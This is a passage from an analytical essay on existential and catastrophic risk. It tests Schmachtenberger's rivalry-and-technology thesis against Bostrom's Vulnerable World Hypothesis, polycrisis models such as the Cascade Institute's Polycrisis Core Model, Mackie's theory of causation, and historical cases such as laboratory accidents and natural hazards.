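Bostrom, who supplied the usual definition of existential risk, has come closer to Schmachtenberger's argument than other academics in the field. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

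Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could instead build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the secret would get out, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. He thinks that more than one person in a million might use such a bomb whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

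Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for roughly the world as it is now. In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them.

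He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. That would be catastrophic but well short of existential, though he notes that one could state a stricter version about existential catastrophe.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong |
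|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives cause it |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology with a hidden danger causes devastation by accident |

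The first-strike example imagines a Cold War in which each side could find and destroy the other's missile submarines. Whoever attacked first would escape serious retaliation, so each side would fear waiting. The "worse global warming" example is a multipolar trap with very many players. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could resemble the first-strike case, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

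Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, and the example supposes that a physics experiment produces one. Physicists consider this extremely improbable, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Before the first atomic test in 1945, other scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had made a comparable mistake, life on Earth might have ended.

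Bostrom reserves Type 0 for accidents that would happen even if everyone were well coordinated. If the Americans had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway because they feared a German one, he would blame the incentives created by competition. He distinguishes disasters caused by rivalry from those caused by ignorance, while Schmachtenberger's broader statements tend to combine the two. Easy nukes could also lead to disaster without rivalry, since one person with a grudge or a delusion could destroy a city.

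### Where Bostrom and Schmachtenberger part

Bostrom and Schmachtenberger both think that increasingly powerful technology is dangerous in a world that cannot coordinate. They also agree that dealing with known dangers one by one is not a complete answer, because more inventions will follow. Bostrom identifies weak preventive policing and weak global governance as the "root cause" of civilisation's exposure. But these weaknesses fail to prevent harm, whereas Schmachtenberger's causes are supposed to produce it.

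Bostrom's claim is also conditional. He calls the truth of his hypothesis "an open question", although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn may contain no black ball. Even if it does, people could prepare for it, so he says the hypothesis does not mean civilisation is doomed. Schmachtenberger's prediction of inexorable self-termination is conditional too, since it assumes that the causes remain, but he does not allow for the possibility that dangerous technologies will be hard to build or easy to defend against.

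Their remedies differ more sharply. Schmachtenberger wants to end rivalry, but Bostrom expects little from attempts to change what people want. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one potential attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across three powers of ten, halving the number of potential attackers has about a 10 per cent chance of preventing disaster, since log₁₀2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.1. Across six powers of ten, the chance is about 5 per cent. Bostrom is more hopeful about softening the motives of a few powerful states, because a first strike would be much less tempting if they regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

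He also rejects a general halt to invention, which would do so much harm that it might itself be an existential catastrophe. He would rather slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

Such measures protect against only some black balls. He argues that general protection would need extremely effective policing and a global authority able to settle the most serious conflicts between states. The authority could be a strong international body or a single dominant superpower. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously records sound and video for computers to check, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

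Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build this system. He warns that it could help despots suppress rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow alternatives. Permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a remedy strong enough to protect against every black ball could also cause such a catastrophe.

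## The views that crises feed one another or share a deeper cause

Estimating each danger separately leaves out the ways one crisis can cause another. Many writers agree with Schmachtenberger that crises are linked but explain the links differently. Researchers who study the polycrisis think crises can make one another much worse without sharing a root cause. Other writers believe there is a root cause but think it lies deeper than the one Schmachtenberger identifies. They attribute rivalry itself to culture, surplus energy, capitalism or domination by elites.

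### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has developed one of the more detailed theories of how crises combine. The theory starts with a single system, such as health or finance. A stress is a process that weakens the system over years or decades, and a trigger is a sudden event that tips the weakened system into crisis. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) uses Covid as an example. The trigger was a virus that jumped to humans. It became a pandemic because people and animals were in closer contact than before, transport networks spread it quickly, and many hospitals were in poor condition.

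Lawrence and colleagues think leaders pay too much attention to triggers. During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several politicians blamed lightning and campfires. Lightning is nothing new, but a warmer climate and poor forest management had left more fuel for fires. As long as such stresses keep growing, they argue, some trigger will almost inevitably occur. Their argument resembles Schmachtenberger's claim that new risks replace the ones people remove, but it doesn't require the same few causes to operate everywhere.

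Crises can spread between systems in several ways. Two systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population fills hospitals and shrinks the workforce. They may share a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted both energy and food supplies. A stress in one system can also produce a trigger in another. Climate change, for example, disrupts habitats, which brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals and their viruses. Some of these links form loops. Economic turmoil can help nationalist leaders win power, and if they cut trade and international cooperation, the turmoil gets worse.

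Crises that feed one another can do great damage without sharing a cause. Suppose two crises would each do 10 units of damage alone, but each also adds half of its total damage to the other. If each ends up doing *x* units, then *x* = 10 + 0.5*x*, so *x* = 20 and the loop doubles the damage. Weakening the link from a half to a quarter would reduce *x* to 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13, even though the original cause of each crisis remained. This is why polycrisis researchers recommend buffers and firebreaks between systems. Schmachtenberger's theory gives such measures a smaller role.

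One crisis can also help ease another. The rise in gas prices after the invasion of Ukraine gave European governments another reason to build wind and solar power. A map that includes only the harmful links between crises makes the world look more fragile than it is.

*Global Systemic Stresses* lists 14 stresses, including climate change, economic inequality and the spread of AI. Its authors chose them by surveying other organisations' risk reports, so the list partly reflects what those organisations already worried about. They also describe five weaknesses that can affect any complex system:

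- Its parts are too similar, like a field planted with a single crop.
- It has too many connections, so a local failure spreads.
- It depends on a few large hubs.
- It outgrows its ability to coordinate itself.
- Small groups gain the power to disrupt it.

Schmachtenberger shares the last of these concerns, but rivalry is not among the five. Rivalry between countries appears only within some of the 14 stresses, for example as geopolitical tensions that unsettle energy supplies and arms races that AI encourages. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* extends this thinking to much larger disasters and shows how features of the whole global system, rather than of any one part, add to the danger. It offers a conceptual framework without measurements, so it can't settle which causes matter most.

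### Fourteen traps

*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) borrows the idea of a trap from evolutionary biology. A trap is a behaviour that once helped but has become harmful and is now hard to abandon. The paper identifies 14 "Anthropocene traps", named after the proposed geological epoch in which humans dominate the planet. These include growth for its own sake, division between countries and weapons that could end civilisation.

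Globaia's online guide *The Anthropocene Traps* uses antibiotics to show how a trap develops. Penicillin solved a real problem, and hospitals and livestock farms came to depend on drugs like it. Resistance then spread between countries faster than anyone monitored it. The health system could now hardly do without antibiotics, even as the drugs stop working.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judged how each of 14 traps affects each of the others, which makes 182 pairs when each direction is counted separately. They concluded that 45 per cent of these interactions are reinforcing and only 3 per cent dampening. In just over half of the pairs, the first trap has no clear effect on the second. Globaia's *Anthropocene Traps*, an interactive version of the research, gives a higher figure of 95 per cent reinforcing because it leaves out these neutral pairs. It counts 87 interactions, which matches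 the total of about 82 reinforcing and 5 dampening pairs that the researchers' percentages imply.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also found that the indicators for ten of the 14 traps were rising. This is evidence that many problems are getting worse, but not that they share a cause.

In this research, the traps fall into three families, each driven by its own loop. In the first, groups compete and grow, which increases their need for resources and leads to further cooperation or conflict. In the second, people use new technology to fix the problems that earlier technology caused. In the third, the world changes faster than people can learn about it, or the harm occurs too far away for them to notice. The first two are close to Schmachtenberger's rivalry, growth and technology. The third comes mostly from ignorance and would remain a problem even if everyone cooperated.

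Globaia also lists division as one of four "hub" traps, which are so well connected that tackling one would weaken many others. This supports Schmachtenberger's emphasis on rivalry, though there are three other hubs. Conflict is also only one of five mechanisms that keep a trap in place, and some of the others work without rivalry. For example, a coal plant lasts about 40 years whether or not its owner has competitors, and nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons.

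### A model of four million futures

The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) models the whole world as 11 systems, such as energy, inequality and world order. Each system has three to five possible states. Health, for example, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. A scenario combines one state from each system, and about 4.05 million scenarios are possible.

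The team then made more than 1,800 judgements about how each state would affect the states of the other systems in 2040. They scored each effect from −3 (high confidence that one state would inhibit the other) to +3 (high confidence that it would promote the other). A state's scores across the possible states of any other system must add up to zero, so if the team thinks failing nation states would fragment the world order, it must also judge that they would make some other world order less likely.

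In *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, Homer-Dixon (2026) explains the calculation with a toy world of three systems. System 1 starts in state B, system 2 in A and system 3 in C. Adding up the scores shows how strongly the other two systems support each state:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support at the start | A: 3, B: −3 | A: 1, B: −1 | A: 2, B: −2, C: 0 |
| Support after system 1 moves to A | A: 3, B: −3 | A: 3, B: −3 | A: 1, B: −3, C: 2 |

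At the start, systems 1 and 3 are both out of balance, because each has another state with more support than its current one. The gap is 6 points for system 1 and 2 points for system 3, so the model moves system 1 to A. That change makes C the best-supported state for system 3, so system 3 stays there. All three systems now support one another, and the world is stable.

The full model repeats this for every scenario until each reaches a stable one. Most of the stable scenarios are bad. The team calls the worst "Mad Max" or "Collapse", and the best "Hope". Hope combines strong democracy, low inequality, clean energy and a rules-based world order, but even there the world warms by 2.5–4°C. The number of scenarios that end in each has changed considerably between versions:

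| Date | Stable scenarios | Scenarios leading to Hope | Scenarios leading to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | About 10,000 | About 540,000 |
| November 2025 | 11 | About 100,000 | About 500,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | About 52,000 | About 688,000 |
| August 2026 | 10 | About 67,000 | About 677,000 |

The November figures come from a webinar that *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025) describes. Homer-Dixon said in the webinar that the rule for moving from one scenario to the next affects the outcome. In the August 2025 results, every unbalanced system could change at once, whereas the April 2026 version changes one at a time and forbids impossible jumps. This probably explains part of the difference.

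About 1.7 per cent of scenarios lead to Hope in the latest version, but the counts are not probabilities, because they give equal weight to every combination of states, however unlikely. The present world is only one of the starting points, and Homer-Dixon (2026) reports in *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* that without intervention it moves towards a "Deterioration" scenario.

Homer-Dixon calls Hope "scientifically grounded", but the model shows only that such a world would be stable if the team's judgements are right. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect mistakes in the scores to be mostly unbiased and therefore to cancel out. But if the whole team overrated the benefits of democracy, for example, many scores would be wrong in the same direction.

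As a check, the team taught Anthropic's AI model Claude the method and asked it to produce its own scores. Homer-Dixon found that 40 per cent of them were identical to the team's and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's version had six stable scenarios, five of them bad and one almost identical to Hope. This is mildly reassuring, but Claude was probably trained on much of the research the team drew on, so it could easily repeat the team's mistakes.

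The published results do not rank the 11 systems by importance. The model also has no state for human extinction, so it is more useful for thinking about catastrophic risk than existential risk.

### Causes beneath rivalry

Cultural accounts begin with values, because values determine what counts as winning. In the earlier lake example, each firm gains 2 by polluting only because its owners care about nothing but money. If their shame at polluting outweighed that gain, the trap would disappear without a fine. According to the overview *Metacrisis*, the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame the worldview of liberal modernity. They argue that this worldview treats people as isolated individuals and encourages them to pursue wealth, power and pleasure instead of mutual recognition. Stein, Schmachtenberger's collaborator, similarly thinks the most pressing problems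 are in people's minds, and looks to education for the remedy.

Schmachtenberger replies that a wiser actor loses to a ruthless one as long as the rules of competition stay the same. A firm without shame would still pollute and could drive the others out of business. In a race between companies, he told Hagens, "the more ethical players have less influence". He also pointed out that European settlers took Native American land because they had more military and economic power, not because they were more ethical.

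Modern values also can't explain why people wiped out large animals long before modernity. But cultures can punish ruthlessness as well as discourage it. Rowson cites the communities Ostrom studied, which managed shared resources successfully, and argues that culture and education help people solve such problems.

Hagens treats energy as more basic than rivalry. He describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that turns energy into goods and profit as fast as it can. Billionaires and politicians do not control it, he argues, because they too have to pursue growth to hold their positions. He traces it back about 10,000 years, to when farming first produced large surpluses, and thinks fossil fuels then greatly accelerated it. His best argument for putting energy before rivalry is that rivalry alone cannot explain when the population surged. People competed for thousands of years while the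 population stayed below roughly half a billion, and it reached eight billion within a few centuries after they began burning coal and oil on a large scale.

Schmachtenberger says he and Hagens are describing the same thing from different perspectives. He accepts that energy makes the problem unusually hard, because every industry and army needs it, whereas tobacco was a single product that campaigners could restrict. But he traces the problem's origin much further back, to stone tools and the competition they intensified. Engineered pandemics are a difficulty for Hagens's account, since making a virus takes very little energy.

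They also disagreed about what one country could achieve. Hagens suggested that a country choosing to use less would suffer at first but might be more resilient in 20 to 40 years. Schmachtenberger answered that its rivals would gain too much of an advantage in the meantime.

Marxists think rivalry is so destructive today because of capitalism. Medieval lords fought constantly, but a lord who farmed no better than his grandfather could usually keep his land. A modern firm that fails to cut its costs may go bankrupt. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood traced this pressure to English agriculture, where tenant farmers had to compete for leases. On this view, capitalism turned rivalry into a permanent need to grow. Schmachtenberger agrees that profit rewards people for passing costs on to others, but he thinks a lasting economy would look nothing like capitalism or socialism.

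Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the Polycrisis Core Model, treats domination as the main underlying cause in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that people lived in fairly equal groups for most of human history, and that hierarchies grew where a few people could seize stored grain, monopolise weapons and stop others from leaving. Their rulers then fought one another for status and territory, harming everyone else. He thinks a small number of governments and companies now create most of the catastrophic risk, and he favours much more direct democracy.

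Schmachtenberger gives a similar account of grain, telling Hagens that stored surpluses led to unequal ownership, class hierarchies and more raiding. But he sees domination as a result of technology and rivalry, so he would expect new leaders to face the same pressures as the old ones. Kemp could reply that ordinary people seldom get to choose whether to race. The United States was a democracy when it built the first atomic bomb, but it did so in secret and without consulting voters.

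Schmachtenberger's reply works well against anyone who expects a single firm or country to change the world by setting a good example, but less well against a change that reaches all the main rivals. He told Hagens that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to move the whole world, and that reaching such agreements would take a "cultural enlightenment". If so, cultural change may be a way to end rivalry, even though rivalry makes it harder.

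### Changing one factor at a time

Each of these accounts predicts that changing its preferred factor, and nothing else, would change the others. History offers some rough tests.

The Soviet Union largely abolished private capital but still drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. That counts against capitalism as the sole root cause, though Marxists can answer that the country faced capitalist rivals. After 1945, France and Germany stopped preparing for war with each other but went on competing in trade, and their use of energy and materials grew rapidly. Ending their military rivalry therefore did not stop them from consuming the substrate, the natural systems their economies depend on.

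When oil became scarce in the 1970s, importing countries did not become noticeably less competitive, although they still had plenty of energy by historical standards. Democracies have very rarely fought one another, which supports Kemp's view of war. But some democracies are among the largest polluters per person, so giving voters more power may do less for the environment than for peace.

None of these tests is conclusive, because only part of the world changed in each, and Schmachtenberger can always say that outside competition kept the change from spreading.

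The Polycrisis Core Model could avoid this problem by changing one factor for the whole world at once. Homer-Dixon reported at the November webinar that the model had produced no route to Hope without democracy, which suggests that democracy is necessary but not that it is enough. In the April 2026 version, he highlighted a scenario leading to Hope that was "only" two material and two social steps from the present world. If no scenario is closer, changing a single system by one step would not be enough, which would favor the network view over any theory with one root cause. But the model has no separate setting for rivalry or worldview, and its results depend on the team's existing beliefs about how each system affects the others.

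## Whether the list of causes covers every major risk

Even if rivalry is a deeper cause than capitalism or culture, Schmachtenberger's list of causes could be incomplete. On The Jim Rutt Show, he claimed that one could prove every risk results from the causes on his list. The claim would be false if even one risk had none of these causes, but whether such a risk exists depends on what counts as a cause.

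### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A necessary cause is one that must be present for the effect to happen. Nobody gets yellow fever without the yellow fever virus, for example. A sufficient cause guarantees the effect, and very few things do that alone. Even the virus will not make an immune person ill. Most causes are neither. They combine with other things to produce an effect that can also happen without them.

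In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explained contributing causes with the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But these three conditions together were sufficient, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit. Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

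In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of *P* if *P* happens when, and only when, the following is true:

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

Here *X* is the rest of the set that contains *A*, and *Y* covers all the other ways *P* could happen. Neither *A* nor *X* is enough by itself.

People often overlook most of the causes that combine to produce an event. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that people tend to think of a switch as the only cause of a light coming on, because flipping it is the last step, even though the wiring, power supply and bulb matter just as much. Similarly, rivalry could be part of the cause of a nuclear war that began with a faulty radar.

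In Mackie's terms, Schmachtenberger claims that every set of conditions sufficient for a catastrophe includes at least one of his causes. A critic can therefore refute the claim by finding one sufficient set that includes none of them.

A backup cause can complicate the obvious test of whether a risk would remain if people removed its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes Billy and Suzy, who both want to break a neighbour's window. Billy breaks it with a rock, but Suzy would have done so if he hadn't. Billy still caused the damage, even though stopping him would not have saved the window. Rivalry could likewise cause a disaster that something else would have brought about anyway. But Schmachtenberger also says that removing his causes would be enough for a civilisation to last, which would be false if a backup cause outside his list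 would still destroy it.

### Nine risks

The broadest version of the list has three causes: rivalry, consumption of the substrate and exponential technology. The 2018 essay also includes the fragility of what people build in the second cause. Schmachtenberger thinks nobody can withdraw the technology, so the most useful test is whether a risk would remain if people dealt with the other two causes but kept it.

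| Risk | Listed causes present | Would it remain if people kept the technology but removed the other causes? | What else it takes | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Rivalry, technology | Hardly, except as an accident with leftover weapons | A decision or mistake that leads to a launch | Near miss during the Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Climate change | Rivalry, consumption of the substrate | No, almost by definition | Cheap fossil fuels | American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, 2001 |
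| Release of an engineered pathogen by a small group | Technology, sometimes rivalry | Yes | People who want to kill on a huge scale | None on a global scale; anthrax letters, 2001 |
| Laboratory accident | Technology, sometimes rivalry | Yes | A dangerous microbe and a mistake | SARS escapes after the 2003 epidemic |
| Natural pandemic | Sometimes rivalry or consumption of the substrate | Yes | A deadly microbe that spreads easily | Black Death, 14th century |
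| Supervolcano | None behind the eruption; fragility adds to the harm | Yes | Failed harvests | Toba, about 74,000 years ago |
| Asteroid | None behind the impact; fragility adds to the harm | Yes | A large object that nobody deflects | The impact that killed off most dinosaurs |
| Solar storm | Fragility, technology | The storm would, but most of the harm would not | Unprotected power grids | Quebec blackout, 1989 |
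| Lasting totalitarian rule | Rivalry for power, technology | Perhaps, and ending only the rivalry between states could make it more likely | A regime that can suppress all opposition | None on a global scale |

Nuclear war fits the theory best. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts how American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. A broken ventilator had let parts of the submarine heat up to 60°C, and crew members were passing out. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and historians usually credit an officer, Vasily Arkhipov, with preventing its launch. The broken ventilator added to the danger, but without the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union there would have been no blockade, depth charges or torpedo.

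Climate change also fits, though less neatly. President George W. Bush showed how a multipolar trap works when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions, objecting that it exempted China and India and would hurt the American economy. But a world government with no competitors could warm the planet just as much if its citizens cared more about cheap energy than about people born a century later. Schmachtenberger's second cause covers that case, but mostly because overloading the atmosphere is a way of consuming the substrate, so calling it the cause of climate change comes close to restating the problem.

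### Accidents and lone attackers

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. About 69 per cent of the incidents involved procedural errors by staff, and eight were fatal. The true number of incidents is probably higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* states that no list of such events is complete, partly because the published cases depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes.

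The 309 incidents included six SARS infections that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them in the same Chinese laboratory. Health officials contained them all. SARS had just killed nearly 800 people, so people would have wanted to study the virus even in a world without rivalry, and some of them would have made mistakes. A laboratory error with a dangerous virus can therefore be enough to cause an outbreak, even without rivalry.

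Other accidents do depend on rivalry. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Without enemies, the Soviet Union would have had no reason to build the plant.

Ending rivalry would therefore probably reduce the risk of accidents but not eliminate it. Suppose there are 100 high-risk laboratories, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a serious escape every year. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If peace allowed governments to close 60 of the laboratories, the chance would drop to about 8 per cent. Over ten years, the remaining 40 would still have about a 55 per cent chance of at least one escape. These figures are invented, but with any error rate above zero, some risk would remain and would accumulate over time.

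Deliberate attacks are similar. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, although a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, rivalry between states helps explain why he had access to anthrax, but not why he used it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had no government laboratory, so its members tried to make biological weapons themselves. They sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over Tokyo in 1993 and killed 13 people with nerve gas two years later. Neither anthrax nor nerve gas spreads from person to person, so these attacks could not have become global. A group with the same motives and a contagious engineered virus might do far more damage.

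To explain lone attackers, Schmachtenberger told Rutt that mass shooters have often lived in isolation, hardly ever seen by their neighbours, and that people can become psychologically damaged without anyone noticing and still have access to power. This explanation is plausible, but unnoticed psychological damage is not on his list of causes. He might argue that a competitive society produces much of the isolation. Yet he also compared such people to cancer cells, which he said arise all the time even in a body whose organs do not compete. By that comparison, a cooperative society would still produce some attackers and would have to limit what they could do.

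Accidents and attacks are therefore a problem for Civilization Emerging's 2018 essay, which is meant to cover all human-induced risks. The SARS escapes were human-induced but required neither rivalry nor the consumption of the substrate. The essay's three causes cover them only because technology is one of the three, and technology is the only one nobody can remove. A civilisation could end rivalry, live within nature's limits and still lose millions of people to a laboratory mistake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise treats malicious use, racing and organisational accidents as separate dangers, so AI may be another exception.

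### Natural hazards

The 2018 essay leaves natural hazards out, but Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* includes several and argues that technology can amplify them. A simple formula from disaster research shows how. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, write it as:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

People cannot control solar eruptions, but they can change how much they depend on electricity. The Economist notes that the Carrington event of 1859 had little effect because it came 20 years before the light bulb. Solar physicists put the chance of another storm that strong at about 1 in 10 over the next decade. Experts disagree about how much damage it would do. Some expect little more than the blackout of several hours that a moderate storm caused in Quebec in 1989, while others expect something close to the collapse of civilisation. Either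 way, this hazard supports Schmachtenberger's point about fragile systems. But people could limit the damage without ending rivalry. According to Mani and colleagues, grid operators could do so by shutting down temporarily when they saw a storm coming.

Amplification explains less about volcanoes, because an eruption as large as Toba's could ruin the harvests even of people who had never used electricity. Mani and colleagues do find that human activity makes smaller eruptions more dangerous. They identify seven "pinch points" where volcanoes lie close to several systems the world relies on, such as shipping routes and undersea cables. Even a fairly small eruption at one of them could disrupt trade worldwide.

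Climate change could also make an eruption worse. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia made Europe's next summer 1–2°C cooler than normal. Models suggest that a similar eruption in a warmer world could cool the planet by up to 60 per cent more than Tambora did. Mani and colleagues put the chance of an eruption on that scale this century at about 1 in 6. Human causes can therefore increase the harm from an eruption that would happen anyway.

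Technology is also the best protection against asteroids. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by 32 minutes. Nobody in 1700 could have deflected an approaching asteroid. Objects more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation, hit the Earth only about once in 700,000 years. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in a million per century, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

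Natural pandemics are a more serious exception. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, long before exponential technology. Rivalry can make a pandemic worse, as it did in 1918, when troopships carried influenza between continents and wartime censors suppressed news of it. *Critical Factors* also lists dense populations, travel and ecological damage as contributing factors. A new disease could still kill millions of people in a peaceful world that protected its ecosystems.

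Natural hazards refute the claim about all risks that Schmachtenberger made to Rutt, but they are unlikely to cause extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to estimate an upper limit on the yearly chance of natural extinction. They found that the chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1 per cent per century. *Extinction of the human species* similarly finds that the risk from outside threats is extremely low and the risk from human-made ones is much more uncertain.

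Humanity's 200,000-year survival is less reassuring about the collapse of modern civilisation, because hardly anyone in that time depended on a power grid or imported food. Schmachtenberger's argument about fragility is therefore stronger for catastrophes than for extinction, since people who permanently lost electricity would suffer terribly, but humans have survived without it before.

### Tyranny and the loss of rivals

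Lasting totalitarian rule is the one risk that might grow if states stopped competing. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that a state that controlled everyone through surveillance would eventually collapse, because it would stifle invention and fall behind in a changing world. This prediction is most convincing when the state has foreign competitors. Nazi Germany fell because its rivals invaded, and the Soviet Union struggled to match the West's economy and weapons. A worldwide regime would still have to cope with droughts and diseases, but no freer country could overtake or defeat it.

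Rivalry is also part of what makes dictatorships brutal. Schmachtenberger argued that dictators have to favour the people just below them, who could otherwise overthrow them, and that anyone willing to use worse methods forces the others to follow. He wants to end this rivalry too, and a society that did so would have no dictators. Partial success would be dangerous, because if states united while their leaders kept competing for power, the winner could control everyone and would have no foreign enemies.

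### How far back the cause lies

A defender of Schmachtenberger could reply that rivalry explains why people built the dangerous technology and guarded it badly. Armies paid for much of the early research into biological weapons, and without military rivalry there might have been no army laboratory for Ivins to take anthrax from. A laboratory racing to publish first may also cut corners on safety. On this view, rivalry can contribute even to a disaster that begins with an accident or a private grudge.

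Tracing causes back like this is reasonable. Mackie discusses a crime committed by two gang members, whose boss would have sent others if they had refused. The two members caused the crime, but Mackie allows that the gang's existence may be a deeper cause. Similarly, a technician's error and an arms race could both have caused the leak at Sverdlovsk.

Anyone who traces causes back far enough can find rivalry behind almost everything, including the protections against these risks. The rockets that make it possible to deflect an asteroid descend from military missiles, and drug companies compete to develop vaccines. If rivalry produces both dangers and defences, it cannot by itself explain why only some technologies turn out to be dangerous.

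Oxygen poses the same problem in explaining house fires. Every ordinary house fire needs it, but it is also present in houses that never burn, so it cannot explain why one house caught fire and its neighbour did not. Mackie called the range of cases being compared the "causal field", and argued that something present throughout the field cannot explain differences within it. For instance, if every man in a group has had the same exposure to radiation, the radiation cannot explain why only some of them developed skin cancer.

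A universal cause can still be worth removing. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a study comparing people with and without lung cancer might find only genetic differences between them, yet most of the cancers would disappear if everyone stopped. Some archives prevent fires by keeping the oxygen in the air too low for paper to burn. Rivalry could therefore be a cause even though it is present everywhere. But because it is everywhere, it gives little help in deciding which danger is most urgent, and the evidence has to come from comparing places or periods with more and less rivalry.

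### Findings that would count against the claim

Such comparisons are possible for some risks, such as laboratory accidents. If rivalry is an important cause of these accidents, laboratories under strong pressure to beat a competitor should have more of them per hour of work than similar laboratories without that pressure. If the rates were about the same, rivalry would explain little about why accidents happen, though it might still explain why some of the laboratories exist. Researchers would need much better records than the incomplete lists of accidents they have now.

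To apply the 2018 claim to single events, a defender would have to define rivalry before looking at the case. One fair definition is that someone created or accepted a danger because a competitor would otherwise have got ahead. A human-made disaster that met neither this definition nor a similarly strict one for consuming the substrate would refute the claim. By this definition, Sverdlovsk was a result of rivalry, but the SARS escapes probably were not. The SARS escapes were far too small to be catastrophes, but a more contagious virus could escape in the same way. The claim is therefore more plausible about many human-induced risks than about all of them.

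## Whether rivalry with ever stronger technology must end in catastrophe

Schmachtenberger could be right that rivalry alone dooms civilisation even if his list of causes is incomplete. He calls the combination of rivalry and exponential technology self-terminating, meaning that it is certain to collapse if it continues unchanged. This is a claim about how risk builds up over time, so we can use basic probability to work out what would make it true.

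### How yearly risks add up

Let *p*ₜ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in year *t*, if none has happened before then. The chance of surviving all *t* years is:

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₜ)

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost equal to e^(−*p*), so the product is roughly e^(−sum of the yearly risks). If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum levels off, so does the chance of survival, and civilisation may last indefinitely.

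The table starts from a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century, which is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

| What happens to the yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 50 years | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays the same | 82% | 37% | 14% | 0% |
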